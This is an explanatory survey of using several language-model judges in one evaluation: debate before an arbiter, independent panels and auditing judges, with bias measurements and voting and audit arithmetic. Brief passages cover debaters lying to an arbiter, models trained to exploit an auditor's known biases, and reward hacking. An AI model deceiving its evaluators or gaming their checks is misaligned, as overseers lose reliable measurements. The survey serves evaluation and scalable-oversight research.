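# Using several AI judges on one evaluation: advocacy before an arbiter, independent panels, and audits of judges

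## The three designs and how they are tested

A model judge is a language model that grades text, usually written by another language model. Developers use judges to rank chatbots and to provide feedback for training new models, because paying people to read everything would be slow and expensive. But a single judge tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake. Three designs use more than one model to try to avoid this. In advocacy, two models argue opposite sides and an arbiter decides. In a panel, several judges assess the same item (such as an answer or a pair of answers) without seeing one another's verdicts. In an audit, another model reviews a judge's verdict and its rationale, the written reasoning given with the verdict.

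Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, popularized the single judge by finding that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time on which of two chatbot answers was better. ChatEval, a system in which several judges discuss an evaluation, appeared the same year. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, then replaced one large judge with a panel of three small ones from different companies. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, credit Wu and colleagues with the first auditor, or "meta-judge", which was part of a 2024 training method. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, later turned the idea into a stand-alone filter for judgments. Advocacy is the oldest of the three designs. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018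 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tried it with language models on both sides.

### What a judge does and how it errs

A judge may score a single answer, or compare two answers to the same question and pick a winner or declare a tie. In either case, the developer can also give the judge a correct answer as a reference. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, while single scores are liable to shift when the developer changes the judge model. References help most where the judge is easily misled. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. The wrong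 answer in the prompt had misled GPT-4, which could solve at least some of these problems when asked directly.

The same work described three biases that later studies often revisit. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. When shown two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 24%. The usual remedy is to run the judge twice with the order swapped and count a win only if both runs agree. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers that their quality does not justify. When the researchers padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate ten points higher than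 people did, though Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to confirm the bias.

Those models have long been retired, and the biases have changed unevenly since. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in the spring of 2026 and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, among eight judges on one dataset, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often when the order of the answers was swapped. Newer models are not always less biased. Norman and colleagues measured a larger gap for GPT-5.4 (0.083) than for GPT-4o (0.045), which is almost two years older.

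Two studies tested length bias differently and got different results. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in many ways besides length, and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and any judge's verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a strong preference for longer answers in two of the same models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a slight preference for shorter ones in Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik expanded answers to nearly three times their length and treated a tie as the right verdict, so any preference counted as bias. Soumik's largest effect, which the classic list leaves out, was for formatting. Four of five judges strongly preferred text with markdown (headings, bullet points) to plain prose with the same content.

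Some of that preference could be good taste, since two human annotators also chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Those four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and only the excess over the human rate is bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) builds this correction into its measurements by taking a judge's preference for a related model's answers and subtracting people's preference for them. It then subtracts the same excess in unrelated control judges. The remainder was still positive for most pairings of judge and related model.

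Averaging repeated scores reduces random error but not systematic error. With random error, a judge may pass a borderline answer on one run and fail it on the next. *RoPoLL* (2026) explains that averaging N scores cuts the variance to 1/N if their errors are independent, centre on zero and are rarely extreme. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines systematic error as deviation in a consistent and predictable way. If a judge adds half a point to every formatted answer, the average of a thousand runs will still include that half point. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly but had the worst position bias of the group.

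A larger test set does not remove systematic error either, as *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows for comparisons between two versions of a system. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An old version that is right 60% of the time then gets a pass rate of 62%, and a new version that is right 70% of the time gets 69%. The measured gain is seven points instead of ten, but the order is correct, and a developer who knows the two error rates can recover the true gain. Now suppose the new version is no more accurate than the old one, but is wordier, and the judge therefore passes 40% of its wrong answers. The new version's pass rate is 70%, compared with 62% for the old one. This eight-point gain is entirely due to judge error, and more test questions will only make it look more certain. To detect the error, the developer needs human labels on outputs from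 both versions.

### One disputed answer, three ways

Suppose an evaluation compares two answers to the question of which planet has the hottest surface. Answer A names Mercury and discusses its closeness to the Sun in two fluent paragraphs. Answer B, a single line, correctly names Venus and explains that its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat. A single judge with verbosity bias picks A and praises the thorough explanation in its rationale.

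Under advocacy, one model is told to defend Mercury and another to defend Venus, regardless of which answer each would have given on its own. In the protocol of Khan and colleagues, both write their opening arguments simultaneously. They then write two more rounds, reading the transcript so far before each, and every argument is limited to 150 words. Each advocate also has a scratchpad for reasoning that neither the opponent nor the arbiter sees. After the last round, the arbiter reads the question, the two answers and the transcript, and picks an answer. Khan and colleagues ran the arbiter twice on every debate, reversing the order of the advocates the second time. In the example, the Venus advocate can point out that Mercury has almost no atmosphere to hold its heat, and the Mercury advocate must respond to that or change the subject. Anyone can check the claims in the resulting transcript,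 but it is much harder to establish which of them, if any, influenced the arbiter's verdict.

The advocates in that experiment could read the story that the questions were about and the arbiter could not, which is unusual for grading, so the advocates had evidence to supply. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, stress that when the arbiter already has the whole task and the answer, argument can only help it check.

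Advocates can also debate a single answer, such as the Mercury answer, with one side arguing for a pass and the other for a fail. A judge prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tells the arbiter that Alice wins if her original final answer is correct and Bob wins if it is not, though Bob never speaks in that version. In CourtEval, which Yu (2025) reviews in *When AIs Judge AIs*, the grader acts as the arbiter and scores the answer before receiving any argument, unlike the arbiter in the Khan protocol. A critic then objects, a defender replies, and the grader revises its score.

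In a panel, three judges, preferably from different developers, each receive the question and both answers and return a verdict without hearing arguments. The calls can run in parallel because none depends on another. An aggregation rule then combines the verdicts into one result. If the verdicts are Venus, Venus and Mercury, a majority vote gives Venus. If the judges instead scored the Mercury answer from 1 to 5 and returned 1, 2 and 5, the mean would be 2.7 and the median 2, so the choice of rule can change the result even with three judges. Verga and colleagues used a vote for right-or-wrong verdicts and a mean for five-point scores, because three judges using a five-point scale often produce no clear majority.

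Keeping the scores separate requires no extra calls and preserves more information. A mean of 2.7 could come from three middling scores or from sharp disagreement. With a full table of each judge's score for each item, a developer can also study the judges. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models graded their own and one another's answers on a ten-point scale. The answers of the small Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 8.02 when Qwen judged them and 5.99 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Zhu and colleagues read this as consistent with self-preference. But the Qwen judge gave all five models averages between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. A merged score would have hidden the evidence for either explanation.

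Neither way of handling the scores removes a bias that every member has. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judges' ratings of a response's verbosity correlated with its raw length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The value of a panel therefore depends on error correlation, the extent to which its members tend to be wrong on the same items.

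An auditor starts from a finished judgment. In this example, the judge has already chosen Mercury, and the auditor receives the question, both answers, the verdict and the rationale. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Oliveira, 2026) distinguishes auditors from judges by whether they receive the rationale. If the rationale relies only on closeness to the Sun, the auditor can identify that as a specific flaw.

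Audit designs differ in what the auditors do with a judgment. In Li and colleagues' system, they only score it from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, and the system discards any judgment whose weighted sum is 4.5 or lower. A judgment with 1 for accuracy, 2 for logical soundness and 4 for everything else totals 3.0, so the system discards it and the item has no verdict. Because accuracy carries only a fifth of the weight, a judgment with 3 for accuracy and 5 for everything else totals 4.6 and is kept.

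Ma and colleagues gave their auditor the judgments of several judges and had it either select the best one or write its own verdict. If every judge had chosen Mercury, an auditor that could only select would have to choose Mercury too, while one that writes its own verdict could choose Venus. An auditor may also overturn a single judge's verdict. In every variant, a developer can keep the original judgment with the audit, then count how often the auditor changed a verdict and check whether any of the changed verdicts had been right.

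Many papers use "debate" for a fourth arrangement, open discussion. In ChatEval, several judges with different personas, such as critic or scientist, read one another's comments and may revise their verdicts. The judges are not assigned sides to defend, and unlike members of an independent panel, they can persuade one another to adopt a wrong verdict.

Some systems fall in between. The "debate" that Ma and colleagues tested has one judge and one critic, whose prompt encourages disagreement, and the judge's last verdict stands. Elasky and colleagues let their critic decide whether to endorse the answer, so the fact that it objects carries information, which it would not if the critic were assigned to object to every answer. An assigned debater need not be wholly partisan. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) includes a prompt with instructions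 for each debater to defend an assigned answer and also state the opponent's strongest correct point.

### Right by what standard

To test whether any of these designs helps, researchers compare its verdicts with reference verdicts. Some use an answer key established by an objective check, such as running a program against its tests. JudgeBench, for example, has an answer key for pairs of answers in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. Others use human labels. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues gathered about 3,000 expert votes.

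An answer key covers only what can be checked. In the planet example, it shows that Venus is right, but not whether one line was enough for the person who asked. It also doesn't show whether a judge knew about the atmosphere or guessed.

Human labels can cover more tasks but are less reliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts agreement between annotators on MT-Bench at 63%; the original work's figure of 80% or more excludes ties. In the same study, 20 graduate-level annotators compared pairs of answers shown in both orders, with different people judging each order. The two verdicts differed for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, but these figures combine position bias with ordinary disagreement between annotators. People also overlook errors in long answers and favour answers that fit their own false beliefs. For example,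 an annotator who thinks Mercury is the hottest planet will label the wrong answer as better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites research reporting that labels for summaries depend on the evaluation protocol and vary widely between annotators.

The choice of standard can change which judge looks good. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Its MT-Bench rank means little because all 21 judges scored close together, but its JudgeBench rank reflects a real gap in scores.

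The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of items on which the verdict matches the standard (with human labels, papers usually call it agreement). For auditors that discard judgments, Li and colleagues report precision, the share of the surviving judgments that are right, which takes no account of how many right ones the auditor threw away. Accuracy flatters a judge when one verdict is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

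κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Observed agreement, p_o, is the share of items on which both sides give the same verdict. Chance agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would match by luck alone, given how often each side uses each verdict. Suppose people pass 80 of 100 answers and a judge also passes 80, and they agree on 70 passes and 10 fails. Observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A judge that passed everything would also agree with people on 80 answers, but its kappa would be zero. Verga and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as moderate and above 0.8 as strong, but note that opinions differ.

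Chance may not explain the whole of a published gap between agreement and kappa. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, and they attribute the gap to chance. But with two equally common verdicts, correcting for chance would lower 0.849 only to about 0.70. Their agreement figure leaves out items that people labelled a tie, and the kappa apparently includes them, so part of the drop must come from judges' trouble with ties.

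When the aim is to rank systems, researchers compare whole rankings. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of systems that two rankings order alike, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. Five systems make ten pairs, so if a judge swaps two neighbours and gets the rest right, tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Spearman's coefficient uses the distance between each system's two ranks and gives 0.9 for the same swap. A judge can have a high rank correlation and still be wrong about many single items. For example, a judge that misgrades a third of all answers can still put five chatbots in the right order if it misgrades each chatbot's answers at about the same rate.

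## What theory predicts for voting, advocacy and auditing

### Majority votes and shared errors

The usual argument for a panel is a theorem about human juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of judges, k, each choose between two verdicts. Each is right with the same probability p, and whether one judge is right gives no information about the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

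P = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i above k/2

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of k. If p is above one half, P rises as the panel grows and approaches 1. With five judges who are each right 80% of the time, all five are right on 32.77% of items, exactly four on 40.96% and exactly three on 20.48%, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time. Nine such judges would reach 98.0%.

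If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives a five-judge majority that is right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. The theorem also assumes that the judges are equally good. One judge at 95% and two at 70% produce a majority that is right 88.9% of the time, which is worse than using the best judge alone. The threshold of one half applies only to a choice between two verdicts. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that with more options, a large enough panel settles on the right one as long as it is the judges' most probable choice. Judges who pick the better answer 45% of the time, a tie 30% and the worse answer 25% would meet that condition.

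Independence is the assumption that model judges are least likely to satisfy. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) cites Condorcet's theorem to justify a majority vote among three classifiers that sort speakers at city council meetings. The classifiers were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and the vote was right 87.7% of the time. The paper calls this consistent with the theorem under weak positive correlation. But three independent classifiers with those accuracies would have reached 94.3%, so the vote gained one point over the best classifier instead of nearly eight. All three ran on the same underlying model, and their errors were probably more than weakly correlated.

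For numerical scores, correlation has an effect that is easy to calculate. Let s² be the variance of one judge's scores and r the average correlation between pairs of judges. The mean of k judges' scores has variance

s² [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

If r is zero, this is s²/k, the usual result for independent measurements. If r is positive, the variance falls toward s²r as the panel grows, but never below it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit for right-or-wrong verdicts, where s² is p(1 − p).

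The survey statistician Leslie Kish turned this variance into a count. The number of independent judges whose mean would vary just as much is

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

When judges make correlated errors, a panel has fewer effective votes than it has judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average error correlation of 0.39 in one panel. At that level, five judges count as about 1.95 votes and nine as 2.2. Adding more judges can never raise the total above about 2.6, the reciprocal of the correlation. Most of a panel's benefit therefore comes from its first few judges, unless a new judge is less correlated with the others than they are with one another.

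The effective number of votes does not account for errors that are the same on every item. If every judge adds half a point to every answer, s² and r do not change, so a panel can have a high effective number of votes and still be biased.

The count also does not determine how often a majority is right, because that depends on more than the correlation between pairs. Two hypothetical test sets show this. In both, the judges err independently on each item, but some items are harder than others. In set A, all judges are always right on one half of the items, and each is right 60% of the time on the other half. In set B, each judge is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest. On both sets, each judge is right 80% of the time overall, r is 0.25, and five judges count as 2.5 votes. A five-judge majority is right on 84.1% of set A and 85.7% of set B. As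 the panel grows, however, its accuracy approaches 100% on A but falls back to 80% on B, because the majority of a large panel is almost certain to be wrong on the items where each judge is right only 40% of the time.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule behind this example. Shared causes of error prevent a growing panel's error rate from falling to zero only if they sometimes make its members worse than chance. If they never do, voting still converges on the truth, but more slowly. A developer who wants to know whether a larger panel would help should therefore look for items on which most judges are wrong, which the average correlation does not reveal.

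Calculating a majority's accuracy from the correlation between judges' errors requires an assumption about how those errors cluster. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies three language models that predict stock movements, assumes that the judges' chance of being right varies between items according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The accuracy of a three-judge majority then falls steadily from Condorcet's value, 3p² − 2p³, to a single judge's accuracy, p, as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. Under the same assumption, if five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, their majority vote is right about 83.5% of the time, compared with 94.2% if they were independent.

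A common alternative gives each judge a hidden, normally distributed tendency to err, partly shared and partly its own. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that the error rate of an unlimited panel in this model is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √ρ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden tendencies, which is higher than the correlation between the resulting errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies the formula to judges that are right 80% of the time, using values of ρ from 0.24 to 0.85 measured between models of different families. Between 21% and 90% of the single judge's error survives in an unlimited panel, which means a final error rate of roughly 4% to 18%. The range is wide because the answer depends so heavily on which models sit on the panel.

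The effective number of votes depends on what the panel is meant to estimate. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) counted the same 32 judges as about two votes when they measured right-or-wrong errors, and as 2.3 to 3.8 votes when they measured how closely the panel's spread of verdicts matched the spread among people. A panel may therefore be somewhat more useful to a developer who wants to know how divided human opinion is than to one who only wants the majority verdict.

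### The case for debate

Advocacy relies on one participant having a reason to expose the other's errors, so it does not need their errors to cancel out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to try to persuade a human arbiter. One wins and the other loses. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar facing a capable opponent should expect to lose, and the best strategy for both players is to tell the truth convincingly.

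"AI safety via debate" illustrates debate before an arbiter with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater gives only the strongest objection to the last statement, so the arbiter follows one line through a large tree of possible arguments. If both debaters choose well, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better.

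"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with a result from complexity theory. The result concerns an arbiter limited to calculations whose length grows as a polynomial in the size of the question. If a single system presents an answer with supporting evidence, the arbiter can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If two systems debate and both play perfectly, an arbiter with the same limit can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP.

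Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2²⁰, or about a million, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it the same way, and Bob chooses again. After 20 divisions the dispute is about a single number, so the arbiter can settle it with some subtraction and one check of whether that number is prime, without counting the primes.

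In this example Bob has to know which half is false, which is already demanding. Irving and colleagues note that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute, and they suggest using the same model for both sides. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) identify a related weakness in the 2018 argument, which assumed that an honest player could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. No real system could do this. Their protocols let the honest player succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many.

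The arbiter must also be able to judge correctly the statement on which the debate ends. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a debate about advanced mathematics may end on a step that uses terms the arbiter has never seen. Following one line of argument also works less well when the right answer depends on weighing many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest letting one player summarize the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they do not know whether that works in general. Grading an essay looks like a hard case because the verdict depends on weighing many small merits and faults.

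Players must also commit to their claims. The paper tested this in a game with images of handwritten digits, which the two players could see but the arbiter, a small image classifier, could not. The players took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the arbiter identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong digit. The experiment also favoured debate because neither player could lie about a pixel, and both played close to optimally by searching thousands of possible continuations with full access to the arbiter's reactions.

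In the original debate game, Irving and colleagues let both players choose their answers, and both may choose the same one, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. Advocacy in evaluation usually assigns one advocate to each answer, so whenever only one answer is right, someone has to argue for the wrong one. Irving and colleagues also assigned sides in their digit experiment, reasoning that if honesty beats any liar, trained players would learn to be honest. Assigned sides are therefore a fair test of the central claim, but they remove one reason for optimism about debate, which is that no player is rewarded specifically for deceiving the arbiter.

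A larger difference is that the theory describes players after training. Its predictions hold at an equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy, and the authors admit that play near the equilibrium might not be honest. An off-the-shelf model told to "defend this answer" has not trained on the game. If such advocates fail to help an arbiter, that is little evidence against the complexity result, and their success would not confirm it either.

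### Discussion without sides

Choi and colleagues reach a much less hopeful result about open discussion among models that answer questions. Their proof treats each model's belief as something like an urn of coloured balls. For example, five identical judges each start with four balls for the right verdict and one for the wrong verdict. Each gives a verdict at random, with an 80% chance of the right one, then sees all five verdicts, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each.

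If four verdicts were right, every urn now holds eight right balls out of ten, and the belief is still 80%. If all five were right, it rises to 90%, and if only three were, it falls to 70%. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel, so the expected belief after the round is still 80%. Mathematicians call a process a martingale when the best forecast of its next value is its present value. More rounds may move a particular discussion towards or away from the truth, but they do not improve accuracy on average.

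The result concerns each judge's accuracy, and a vote taken after the discussion can still be less accurate than one taken before it. In the example, the majority of the five original verdicts is right 94.2% of the time. After one round, each judge is still right 80% of the time, but all five have updated on the same verdicts, so their errors now have a correlation of 0.05. Voting helps less when errors are correlated, and the majority of the new verdicts is right only 92.0% of the time.

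The proof requires that each judge's belief equal the average belief of the judges whose verdicts it sees. This holds for identical judges that all see one another's verdicts, and for a judge that only rereads its own. The condition can fail when judges in a ring see only their neighbours' verdicts, though Choi and colleagues found that a ring behaved almost the same way in their tests. For a mixed group, they prove a weaker result about the group's combined belief, which applies if every judge sees the same number of verdicts and all the initial beliefs have equal weight.

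Their experiments partly support the model. Across seven tests, five copies of the small Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 76.9% accuracy with a simple vote and 73.8% with the best form of discussion. On several tests, the average accuracy of the individual copies barely changed over five rounds, as the theory predicts. But on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which looks more like discussion steadily lowering accuracy than leaving it unchanged on average. Only one test resembled judging, asking which of two replies was more helpful or harmless. Both voting and discussion scored close to 50% on it, so it could hardly have shown a benefit from either.

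Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) also found that discussion can reduce accuracy. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, they had groups of three models discuss questions for two rounds. On common-sense questions, all ten groups were less accurate after discussion than when they voted without it, by between 0.8 and 8 points. On school mathematics, six of the ten improved. The models often abandoned right answers after reading a peer's reasoning for a wrong one. A martingale has no such drift toward error, so the theory may underestimate the harm from discussion in some settings.

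The urn model is too pessimistic in other ways. It adds the same ball for a careful proof as for a guess, so it assumes that the quality of an argument has no effect. If right answers persuade more often than wrong ones, belief drifts towards the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents both the martingale result and a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat the initial vote when someone offers an answer strongly consistent with the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer drifts upward if models report their confidence, others give confident answers more weight, and confidence correlates with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) obtains an upward drift by training models to criticize more accurately what they read.

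These results make the martingale a useful baseline, because a discussion can beat it only if something in the discussion favours right answers. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses this baseline and finds that the older Qwen 2.5 3B behaves much as the martingale predicts, while the newer Qwen 3 4B improves over successive rounds. The models that Choi and colleagues tested may have been too weak at recognizing good arguments to beat the baseline.

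The martingale result and the case for debate are compatible because they cover different arrangements. Irving and colleagues consider two opponents and a separate arbiter, and the outcome depends on what the opponents say. Choi and colleagues consider peers with no assigned sides who respond to one another's verdicts. Applying their urn model to assigned advocates would give absurd results. If an arbiter started with four balls for the right verdict and one for the wrong one, hearing one advocate on each side would add a ball for each verdict. The right verdict's share would fall from 80% to 71% before the arbiter considered any arguments. An assigned advocate's support carries no information, so any benefit must come from the content of the arguments, which the martingale result does not cover.

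### When to overturn a verdict

An auditor can help only if it catches more errors than it creates, which is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose that there are two possible verdicts, that the judge is right with probability a, and that the system reverses every verdict the auditor flags. Let h be the share of wrong verdicts that the auditor flags and f the share of right verdicts that it flags by mistake. Accuracy after the audit is

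a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Reversing every verdict an auditor flags can raise a weaker judge's accuracy but lower a stronger judge's. For example, an auditor might flag 60% of errors and 10% of right verdicts. If the judge is right on 80 of 100 items, the auditor flags 12 of the 20 errors and 8 of the 80 right verdicts, so reversing them all leaves 84 right. If the judge is right 95% of the time, the same auditor corrects 3 errors per 100 items but spoils 9.5 right verdicts. Accuracy falls to 88.5% because the better judge leaves fewer errors to correct and more right verdicts to spoil.

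Reversing flagged verdicts helps when (1 − a)h is greater than af, or equivalently when

h / f > a / (1 − a)

The left side describes the auditor, and the right side gives the odds that the judge is right. This auditor's ratio is 6, which is above the odds of 4 for the 80% judge but below the odds of 19 for the 95% judge. It breaks even with a judge that is right 85.7% of the time. To help the 95% judge while still catching 60% of its errors, the auditor would have to flag fewer than 3.2% of right verdicts. The condition is met only when more than half of the flagged verdicts are wrong, so a developer can check it by having people label a sample of flagged items, without estimating h or f.

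If the auditor judges the item again and flags any disagreement, reversing the flagged verdicts amounts to replacing the judge with the auditor, which helps only if the auditor is more accurate. A weaker auditor can still be useful, but it must flag only the verdicts for which it has good evidence of error.

The condition becomes stricter when there are more than two possible verdicts, because rejecting a wrong one does not reveal the right one. Suppose the auditor's replacement for a wrong verdict is right only half the time. For the judge that is 80% accurate, the audit now corrects 6 errors per 100 items and still overturns 8 right verdicts, so accuracy falls to 78%.

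Errors that the judge and auditor share weaken an audit, just as shared errors weaken a panel. If both prefer long answers, the auditor will tend to approve the verdicts that the judge got wrong for that reason. If the auditor misses every shared error and catches 60% of the others, h falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when half of the judge's errors are shared, and auditing the 80% judge lowers accuracy to 78%. When a third of the errors are shared, the audit leaves accuracy unchanged. A developer who measures h with artificial errors, such as deliberately reversed verdicts, may overestimate it, since the auditor may not be inclined to make those errors itself.

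Adding more auditors does not always help. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who checks a language model's claim over several rounds and rejects it if any check fails. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. If a true claim passes each check with probability 98%, it passes ten checks only about 82% of the time. The same trade-off applies to auditors. The following calculations show it for the auditor described above, assuming that two auditors err independently.

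| What happens to flagged verdicts | Accuracy with an 80% judge | Accuracy with a 95% judge |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 80% | 95% |
| One auditor; reverse every flagged verdict | 84% | 88.5% |
| Two auditors; reverse if either flags | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| Two auditors; reverse only if both flag | 86.4% | 95.9% |
| One auditor; an error-free person decides flagged items | 92% | 98% |

Requiring both auditors to agree reduces the share of errors caught from 60% to 36%, but it cuts false alarms from 10% to 1%, so even the 95% judge gains slightly. If the two auditors were built on the same model, they would share many false alarms and the gain would be smaller. Sending flagged items to a person works best in both columns because a false alarm then adds work but does no damage. The person would have to review 20% of the items for the 80% judge and 12.5% for the 95% judge.

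Discarding flagged judgments makes the remaining ones more accurate under a condition that is even easier to meet, which is that the auditor flags a larger share of errors than of right verdicts (h > f). In the example, accuracy rises from 80% to 90% for the weaker judge and from 95% to 97.7% for the stronger one. But if the discarded items come mainly from one of the systems under comparison, removing them may distort its score.

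Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on average rates, because their guarantees require a limit on how often a false claim can pass a check, whatever strategy the model making the claim follows. A model auditor with known biases offers no such limit, because the model being audited could learn to exploit them. An auditor that catches 60% of ordinary errors might catch far fewer once developers train models to satisfy it.

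### How many human labels a judge can replace

Developers can use human labels to correct a judge's systematic errors. The standard method is to have the judge score a large number of outputs and have people label a small sample of them. The average difference between the judge's scores and the human labels on that sample estimates the judge's bias, which the developer subtracts from the judge's average score on the large set. The resulting estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. Adding the judge's scores to the human labels makes the estimate more precise, so the developer needs fewer labels for the same margin of error.

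Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove how large that saving can be when both the judge and the people give right-or-wrong verdicts. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones on the outputs of the model under evaluation. No method that is right on average can stretch the human labels by a factor of more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

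This limit holds even with unlimited judge verdicts. A correlation of 0.5 makes 1,000 labels worth at most 1,333, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth at most about 5,260.

They then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half of the time but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. In that case, a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, so a developer who would need 1,000 without a judge needs at least 500 with one, and usually more. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a judge recognizes 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The squared correlation ρ² is then 0.26, and the developer still needs about 735 labels.

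This matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. An extreme example shows what can happen without correction. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing a model's answers with its own, which are right 80% of the time. One new model is right on every question the judge gets right and on half of the others, for a true score of 90%. A second model is right on every question. The first agrees with the judge on 90% of the questions and the second on only 80%, so the judge ranks the perfect model lower. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the better models are right on every question the judge gets right.

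The limit of two applies where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to four. Savings can therefore be larger on tasks whose answers are easy to check, or when strong judges evaluate weak models. In tests on two benchmarks with right-or-wrong judge verdicts, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

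The proof does not depend on the judge being a language model. The authors point out that it also applies to the majority vote of a group of crowdworkers, and by the same reasoning it covers the verdict of a panel, an arbiter or an audited judge. Any of these designs can exceed the factor-of-two saving in human labels if its final verdicts are more accurate than the model it evaluates. A vote can achieve this when its members' errors are independent enough, but if the panel shares the evaluated model's misconceptions, adding more judges will not reduce the number of human labels below half.

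## Panels of independent judges compared with human labels

### Three small models against GPT-4

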